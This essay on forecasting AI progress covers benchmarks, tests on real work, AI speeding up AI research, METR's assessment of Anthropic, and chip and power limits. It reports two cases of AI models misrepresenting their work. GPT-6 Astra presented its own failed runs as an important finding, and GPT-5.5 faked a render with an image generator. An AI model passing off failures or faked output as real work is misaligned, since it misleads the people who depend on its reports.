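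Data from a second company would help show whether the bend is specific to OpenAI. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. Only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because the companies use different data and tokenizers.

### Two ways to extrapolate badly

One mistake is to project a straight line. Todd's FrontierMath forecast of 32% was too low partly because he thought in percentage points, and partly because he assumed a pace between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. Projecting a straight line could be a mistake for loss too. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take about three years at the 2022 to 2025 rate, but about five or six months at the rate since February.

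The opposite mistake is to extend an exponential trend without asking what drives it. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extrapolates from METR's seven-month doubling time to predict AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". GPT-4's 50% horizon was about three and a half minutes, and 5,000 times that is about 290 hours. The prediction therefore amounts to AI with even odds of completing a software task that takes a person less than two months of full-time work. That would be remarkable, but a 5,000-fold increase in task length isn't a 5,000-fold increase in what an employer would call capability. The prediction also assumes that whatever kept the horizon doubling will continue for another four or five years.

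That supply could change in either direction. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that progress before 2030 will plateau for lack of data or energy, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up AI research. If the horizon doubles each time effective compute grows by some fixed multiple, and that growth slows to half its present rate, the horizon's doubling time would lengthen from four months to eight. The horizon would then reach a working month in early 2030, after 46 months instead of 23.

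## How far AI is from doing whole jobs

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra did far better on some benchmarks than on ordinary office work:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, a later version of Chollet's puzzle test | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest problems | 98% |
| OSWorld 2.0, jobs done by operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Tasks from Epoch AI's own staff | 65% |

The two near-perfect scores and the computer-use result come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The 65% is the share of Epoch AI's requirements that the average piece of work met, and Epoch AI would reject or send back work that met only that share.

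### Tests on real work

Epoch AI began its tests with work its employees do regularly. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch AI graded the results against the standards it applies to its staff. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI.

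GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead in October. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, a large difference that does not show up on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, where the two roughly tie.

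The models made mistakes that a good manager would notice quickly. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from October, when GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so small that 22% of the runs returned no answer. The model then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

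Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a narrow sample, and a single attempt at each makes the scores noisy. But the leading score rose 17 points in about a month, which is very fast if the two rounds were equally hard. Epoch AI has also dropped the task of making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with 240 real freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the projects were worth more than $144,000 in total. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's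 *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%. Import AI (2026) gives 16.1% and dates the jump to July 2026.

The odds of success therefore doubled about every three months. If that continued, AI would complete half the projects by about February 2027. But some of the improvement came from better software around the models and a larger budget for each project, and those gains may be hard to repeat.

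### Rising tides and crashing waves

In a much larger study, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech found that AI already does acceptable work on most of the tasks they tested. They took 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. They kept only tasks that involve text and on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They then gave about 12,000 examples of these tasks to a pool of 41 models. People with experience of the work made more than 60,000 evaluations of the models' answers, on a scale from 1 to 9.

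On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models of mid-2024 produced work of at least "minimally sufficient" quality about 60% of the time. By the third quarter of 2025, the figure was above 70%. If the trend continues, the success rate will reach 88–97% by 2030, depending on task length.

"Minimally sufficient" means a score of 7, the lowest at which a manager would use the work without edits. Across all models and tasks, 60% of answers reached that level, 50% were at least as good as an average worker's and 27% were better. The models didn't have to find out what the job involved, because each prompt contained all the necessary information. They had to answer in at most 700 words, and they didn't open files, use software or ask anyone questions. Some of the tasks take people days, and much of that time presumably goes into finding out what the answer should say.

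This probably explains most of the difference from the Remote Labor Index, where the best agent scored 2.5% at almost the same time as models passed 70% in the MIT study. The index requires finished products, such as a 3D model with photorealistic renders, and one bad component can make the whole project fail.

Mertens and colleagues were mainly interested in how automation spreads. In a "crashing wave", AI nearly always succeeds on tasks up to a certain length and nearly always fails on longer ones. A modest improvement raises that length, and within a year or so AI can do tasks that workers had thought were safe. In a "rising tide", AI has a fair chance at tasks of every length, and each improvement raises all the success rates by a few points.

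In the MIT data, AI's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. If AI succeeds on 60% of tasks of a given length, the fitted curve predicts 53% for tasks ten times as long. On METR's mostly technical tasks, the same calculation gives 34%. The researchers tested whether METR's very short tasks or errors in the estimated durations could explain the difference, and neither explained much of it. The kind of work probably explains more. The Center for AI Safety also found that success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. Forecasts based on time horizons may therefore be a poor guide to work outside programming.

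AI is improving gradually at nearly all text-based work at once, which gives people more warning than sudden jumps would but leaves them fewer kinds of work to move into. Mertens and colleagues consider their 2030 projection a fast scenario, since growth in compute may slow. But their data end in 2025, before most of the acceleration of 2026, so progress could also be faster than they project.

### The abilities that are still missing

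People who doubt that AI is close to human level most often cite gaps in learning on the job, judgment and physical work. LeCun, Marcus and Chollet predicted versions of these gaps, which are closing at different speeds.

**Learning and memory.** Current models don't learn on the job as employees do. They can save notes to read later, but they have to recognise what is worth writing down. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI gets better with repeated attempts. The first results suggested that it struggles to do so.

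AI has improved much faster at the video game Slay the Spire. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of runs at the easiest setting. But that improvement came from newer models replacing older ones, so it is little evidence of whether a single model learns as it plays. Models can also draw on years of writing about the game. On its sequel, which came out in 2026, GPT-6 Astra won 35% of runs at the hardest setting, while top players win about 95%.

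Models can now keep track of their work for about a day. *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a test in which agents handle changing responsibilities for nine simulated hours while following an organisation's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, and 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. If each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week only 16% of the time. The near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that models can adapt to new problems within a short session, but there is much less evidence that they can build up experience over months. This gap is therefore closing quickly for short jobs and at an unknown rate for long ones.

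**Judgment on open-ended tasks.** In Epoch AI's October round, the leading models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. *DAYJOB* (2026), from Surge AI, a company that sells training data to AI developers, shows how a competent answer can fall short. A client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that she would qualify for a large tax exclusion on either date. But it didn't warn her, as a good accountant would have, that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter a great deal if the sale fell through.

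Unwritten company rules cause similar trouble. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tested coding agents on ten problems from companies' private code, where the agents had to work out each company's conventions. The best agent, Fable 5.1, scored 38.8%. Ten problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the score is far below what leading models get on public programming tests. Still, AI judgment is improving. Epoch AI's leading score has risen, and scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen sixfold. Both measures include a lot of open-ended work, so this gap will probably close within years rather than decades.

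**Physical work.** Evidence of rapid progress is weakest for robots. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed reasoning about physical space among the seemingly simple things that leading systems still did badly. Floor plans and 3D models on the Remote Labor Index have become visibly more accurate since then, but a robot also has to control its grip and react when something slips. The MIT study leaves out purely physical tasks, so its highest success rate, 69% for installation, maintenance and repair, shows only that AI is good at the written part of a mechanic's job.

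Forecasts for robots differ widely. Erdil expects laundry-folding robots in 2027, while Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, expects humanoid robots to affect employment in a later wave than AI that does office work. Slow progress in robotics would delay only the milestones that include physical work, such as HLMI. Measurement is also limited. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 benchmarks for AI agents to O\*NET and found that they cover 924 of its 18,797 tasks, about 5%.

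### Why a job is harder than its tasks

Suppose a job consists of 20 steps, AI gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. The AI would then complete the whole job correctly 36% of the time (0.95^20). To succeed at the whole job 95% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time.

Because errors compound across steps, gradual gains in reliability on each step can produce a much sharper gain on the whole job. If reliability on each step climbs from 88% to 97%, the range Mertens and colleagues project for 2030, the chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 8% to 54%. Workers could therefore see AI fail at their whole job for years while it steadily improved at every part of it.

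But people also make mistakes, and they get through long jobs by noticing and fixing them. An AI can do the same. Suppose it checks each step and, when it finds an error, tries once more with the same 95% chance of success. The result then depends on how many errors the check catches:

| Share of errors caught | Reliability per step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 36% |
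| 20% | 96.0% | 44% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 59% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 79% |
| All | 99.8% | 95% |

In programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the work, AI can keep trying until it succeeds, but nobody has a reliable checker for a tax plan or an advertisement.

The Center for AI Safety had a second AI agent review each project as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the reviewer was satisfied or the budget ran out. This improved the results, but retrying helps little when the reviewer misses the same flaws as the worker. A separate AI judge, built to replace the Center's human graders, accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, so at least 65% of the work the judge passed was unacceptable. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a render of a bathroom, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model.

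The simple calculation still underestimates how often AI succeeds at long tasks. If AI succeeded at 60% of one-hour tasks, and a ten-hour task were ten of those in a row, it would complete 0.6% of ten-hour tasks. The MIT curve predicts about 53%. Evidently, longer tasks don't add many more steps where a single error ruins the whole task, at least when the AI has all the information at the start.

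### How quickly firms have taken up AI

People have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading systems every week by early 2026. They put use at more than half the population in some countries, but probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

AI has so far had little visible effect on the financial results of most large companies. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports that the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo looked at 493 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Neither their profit margins nor their inflation-adjusted revenue per worker had risen. This is hard to reconcile with AI having taken over a large share of their work, though AI may have saved them money that competition forced them to pass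 on to customers.

Mertens and colleagues give several reasons why adoption can lag behind capability. In their study, the AI received all the information it needed, but a firm has to collect it from its own systems and staff, sometimes under legal restrictions. Fitting AI into existing work can also be expensive, especially for a small firm. And many jobs mix text-based tasks with physical or personal ones, so a firm that automates some of the tasks may still need the worker.

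Even without these obstacles, AI that often fails may not be worth using. Projects on the Remote Labor Index were worth about $600 on average, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each. Suppose a client tries the AI first and hires a freelancer only if the result is unacceptable. At a success rate of 15.8%, each attempt saves an average of $95 in freelancer fees, so the client loses $55 if the AI spends its whole budget, and someone still has to check the work. With the same spending, and ignoring the cost of checking, the client breaks even at a success rate of 25% and saves $150 per project at 50%. A firm may therefore have good reason to ignore AI for years and then adopt it within months, even if the technology improves steadily.

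## Whether AI can speed up its own development

AI companies have adopted AI much faster than most other firms, and they use it to build more AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems. If that goes far enough, and there is enough compute, an AI system could design and develop its own successor without human help, which is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable.

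The feedback argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. In this argument, AI speeds up research by doing some of it, and the research produces better AI, which does more of the research and makes the next improvement arrive sooner. But later improvements may also be harder to find, so the gains could come more and more slowly even if AI speeds up its own development.

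### When the loop accelerates

Economists have a standard model of research that shows what acceleration requires. Let A be software efficiency, the capability a company gets from a given amount of compute. Let E be research effort. Then:

Growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the pace, and lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If λ and β are both 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last.

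With human researchers, E grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. E then rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes c × A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows if it is smaller. Forecasters usually write the condition for acceleration as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

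Take λ as 1 and suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes six months:

| Doubling | Months if r = 0.7 | Months if r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| 3rd | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| 4th | 14.6 | 3.7 |
| 5th | 19.7 | 3.2 |
| All five | 59 | 22 |

If r is 0.7, each doubling of efficiency takes 2.7 times as much effort as the one before, but the AI workforce has only doubled, so it takes 35% longer. If r is 1.3, each doubling takes only 1.7 times as much effort, so the doubled workforce finishes it in 15% less time. A 32-fold gain in efficiency then takes under two years, compared with almost five if r is 0.7.

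With r at 1.3, any number of doublings would take less than 41 months in total by this formula. No real technology can improve without limit, so r would have to fall at some point. Even with r below 1, there could be a burst of rapid progress. If automation suddenly multiplied research effort by ten, the first few doublings would come much faster than before, even though each took longer than the last.

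Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Davidson and Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). If r is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it exceeds 1 is about 58%. Epoch AI's researchers had earlier estimated r at about 0.8 for a chess program and about 1.4 for image recognition. All of these figures predate the advances of 2026. They also come from periods when the number of researchers and their compute grew together, so it is hard to know what growth in either alone would have achieved.

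### From faster coding to faster research

The theory doesn't settle the matter, so the best evidence comes from measuring whether research has sped up. In early 2025, METR ran a trial of individual programmers, in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

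That result is now out of date because the tools have improved. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, and the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, while new recruits took 4% less. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. Both probably understate the speedup, since some developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI, and METR had cut their pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also couldn't reliably say how long each task had taken. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but called its data very weak evidence of how much.

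The gap between what developers believed and what METR measured is still a reason to distrust self-reports. In informal emoji polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model sped up their own work about 12 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence.

Counting code avoids the problem of perception but has other problems. Anthropic reported that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure still implies that coding agents more than doubled each researcher's output. His calculation assumes that code is as good as it used to be and no more verbose. Others at METR disagree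 with him.

They disagree partly about how much the rest of a researcher's work limits the amount of code she produces. Consider a researcher who used to spend half her time writing code, and whose every result takes a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thinking. If writing code took no time, she could spend all her time thinking, which would double both her results and her code but could not increase her code eightfold. A reply to Kwa makes this point about strict bottlenecks and implies that Anthropic's staff must now be writing more code per result. Some of that code probably runs experiments that nobody would have bothered with before, and some of it is probably waste.

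Outside estimates in the first half of 2026 were lower. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic some months later. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought researchers had become noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

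### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the progress of a whole company, and published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not try out Anthropic's unreleased models themselves.

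The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025 and found that it rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The comparison included models that Anthropic never released, dated from when most employees could use them. Including them matters because a company's latest public model may be well behind the one its researchers are using.

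The true uncertainty is larger than the interval, which covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or method. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated.

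Based partly on evidence that isn't public, most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate doesn't cover open-ended work, and METR says it is uncertain how progress on well-specified tasks relates to progress on that work.

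METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. This guess is weaker than the estimate of overall speed, because no benchmark can show why a company is getting faster. Anthropic's employees also disagreed about the cause. One told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

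The speed-up so far has come mainly from AI helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". So Anthropic hasn't yet reached the case in the growth model where AI does all the research.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

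Other parts of the process give some reason for caution. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment, but it noted that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions. METR disclosed all of this itself, which is reassuring about its honesty, but readers still have to take the 80% largely on trust.

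Anthropic had been slightly more cautious in its public risk report in August, which described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the company had passed that figure, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

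Doubling the pace of progress has consequences under Anthropic's safety policy, which defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. In a filing before its stock-market launch, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted material.

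### How a factor of 2 becomes 1.7

For the AI Futures Project, Lifland and colleagues put the acceleration caused by AI alone at 1.7 times the historical pace, using METR's factor of 2 for the total acceleration and its 80% for AI's share. Their figure matches a calculation in which causes multiply: AI contributes 2^0.8, or 1.74, and the other causes contribute 2^0.2, or 1.15, for a total of 2. Taking 80% of the *extra* speed would instead give 1.8, so the choice of method makes little difference.

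The inputs matter much more. With AI's share fixed at 80%, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for the total speed-up puts AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4 times. The comparison with all developers gives a total of 1.4 times, which puts AI's contribution at only 1.3. Lifland and colleagues consider 1.7 to be five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. A speed-up of 1.2 or 1.3 would still be useful to developers, but it would support the group's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 much less strongly.

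If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was only repeating the jump OpenAI got from large-scale reinforcement learning in 2024, METR's 80% is far too high, and the speed-up won't lead to further speed-ups. Nobody attributed OpenAI's jump to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. Nostalgebraist's explanation fits METR's view that other factors were important in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgment that AI had become the main cause by October 2026, but much of the evidence for that judgment is redacted.

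### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

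The 88% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person who spends ten minutes directing a change that once took a day counts as having contributed. Anthropic's researchers also steer their AI, yet METR thinks the company's progress has doubled in speed. The steady index is stronger evidence. If AI were speeding up research everywhere as much as METR believes it is at Anthropic, Google DeepMind's line should have bent too, unless its staff use AI less effectively or its research had otherwise been slowing down.

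However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, later called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports the remark, which comes from an interview published on 29 November. The situation may have changed since the October figures, or he may have meant AI's help in general, which would be consistent with the October report. An executive's remark in an interview also deserves less weight than a measured trend. Until Google DeepMind publishes newer figures, the safest reading is that Anthropic's acceleration is not yet typical of the industry.

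### Whether experiments need more compute

The main objection to the feedback argument is that AI researchers learn what works by running experiments, which need compute. Google DeepMind's explanation for Argon's score points to this problem. AI can supply more ideas and code, but researchers may still wait weeks for chips to run an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, models the pace of software progress as labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, ten times as much research labor and ten times as much compute for experiments make progress ten times as fast, while ten times the labor alone makes it only 3.5 times as fast. AI would have to multiply research labor by 2.6 to make progress 1.7 times as fast without extra compute. Lifland and colleagues likewise stress that a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress is a much bigger achievement than making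 employees 1.7 times as productive.

The same exponents could imply a slowdown instead of an explosion. Suppose r was 1.3 in a period when labor and compute grew together. If only labor can grow, extra effort counts for 55% as much, and r falls to about 0.7. On these assumptions, the original r would have to be above 1.8 for progress to accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. This is close to the main point on which Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about a software-only singularity.

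Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies the objection to METR's findings. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but companies also use compute to test ideas, and Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its researchers more of it as AI made them more productive. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI itself. By a rough calculation, labor would account for 55% of the joint effect if labor and experimental compute grew in proportion, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. The AI-driven speed-up would then be about 1.4 times instead of 1.7.

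His conclusion depends on how much compute Anthropic actually added, which can't be inferred from its incentive alone. It also depends partly on how causes are counted. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them more useful, AI was still a cause of the acceleration. The distinction still matters for future progress, because a company can copy AI researchers immediately but has to wait for chips. Tadepalli also sees it as a reason for regulators to restrict compute for research.

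People who expect an explosion reply that better judgment can make each experiment more informative, so a company needs fewer of them. AI can also catch a bug before it wastes a week of computing, or stop a failing run early. They also point to more efficient software. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability with the same chips. Compute for experiments would then effectively grow along with labor, even without new hardware.

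Whether more AI labor can speed up research without more compute depends on the size of experiment that researchers need. Whitfill and Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labor could substitute for compute fairly easily. When they assumed that useful experiments had to keep pace with the size of the largest models, labor was of little use without more compute. Data from four companies over ten years can't show which assumption is right, and the period ended before AI did much of the research.

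According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a main conclusion of METR's more recent assessment is that the evaluators saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives this finding a one-year horizon. The finding is evidence against a bottleneck that is already severe, but a milder one could easily stay hidden while Anthropic keeps adding chips, and Anthropic redacted the details about bottlenecks.

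### What researchers expected in 2025

In August and September 2025, before most of this evidence existed, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers about the feedback argument for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). They invited 182 people, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven participants worked at a leading AI company, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from other firms and nonprofits.

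Seventeen of the 25 participants described roughly the same path. AI would first speed up programming, then take over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally run whole research cycles by itself. One professor predicted that people would then become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them. Twenty participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

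They disagreed about what would come after, with company researchers taking explosive growth more seriously than academics did. Company researchers had seen more of the technology and had access to far more compute, so they may have known more about how quickly AI was improving. They also had more reason to believe in their employers' plans. The sample can't separate these explanations. Five of the nine academics were doctoral students, and Field and colleagues found several participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", which probably left out academics who thought the idea too far-fetched to write about.

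Participants also expected the evidence to become harder to get. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. Twelve of the 25 participants mentioned companies' wish to keep an advantage over competitors, and Anthropic later gave much the same reason for its redactions.

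## Chips, electricity, cooling and data as limits on growth

Automated researchers would run on chips that people still have to make, power and cool. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold every year since 2020. Another five years at that pace would multiply it by more than 3,000. Epoch AI has little data on the largest models since early 2025, so outsiders can't be sure the pace has held.

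### The 2024 projection

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, published in 2024, examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. On that trend, the largest training run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated four limits separately. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, Nvidia's best AI chip at the time.

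| Limit | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest run it would allow (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

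Latency limits training because each step has to finish before the next can start. With more chips, a company can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra text hardly improves the model. The number of steps that fit into a few months therefore limits the size of a training run, however many chips the company owns. This limit is at least 15 times the size of the projected 2030 run, so it shouldn't matter before the 2030s.

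Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. By late 2025, memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on making AI chips.

### One training run, from FLOP to megawatts

A training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP would use ten times as much compute as the run for xAI's Grok 4, the largest Epoch AI had identified by early 2026.

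1. **Speed.** One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can do about 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Real runs are slower, because chips wait for data and for one another. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 16,000 H100s 72 days and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which works out at 40% of the chips' top speed. At 40%, a Blackwell chip does 1.8 × 10^15 useful operations a second.
2. **Chips and days.** Dividing 5 × 10^27 by 1.8 × 10^15 gives 2.8 × 10^12 chip-seconds, or 32 million chip-days. With 300,000 chips, the run takes 107 days.
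3. **Power.** Each chip draws about 1,000 watts. Chips account for only about 40% of a site's power, as Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports, so the site needs 2,500 watts per chip, or 750 megawatts.

The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and could finish a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's in about seven weeks. The 2030 run would be 40 times larger than that.

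### Chips and the memory shortage

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks three inputs to AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the logic, the part of the chip that calculates. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory fast enough to keep the logic supplied with data. TSMC then joins the logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of any of the three delays the finished chip.

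Advanced packaging was the bottleneck in AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from roughly 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the bottleneck instead. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding phone makers, but they could get little more HBM this way because hardly anyone else was buying it.

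SK hynix thinks the memory shortage will last through 2030, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. It has effectively sold its output through 2029, and customers want more than twice what it can supply (董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, on the October earnings call). Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027 and expects supply to stay tight in 2028 (권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상" [DS 컨콜종합]*). Memory makers have an interest in predicting a long shortage, because customers who believe them sign long contracts at prices that favor the makers. But customers have also paid deposits, and some are switching from 12-layer memory stacks to eight-layer ones so that they can build more chips from the same supply.

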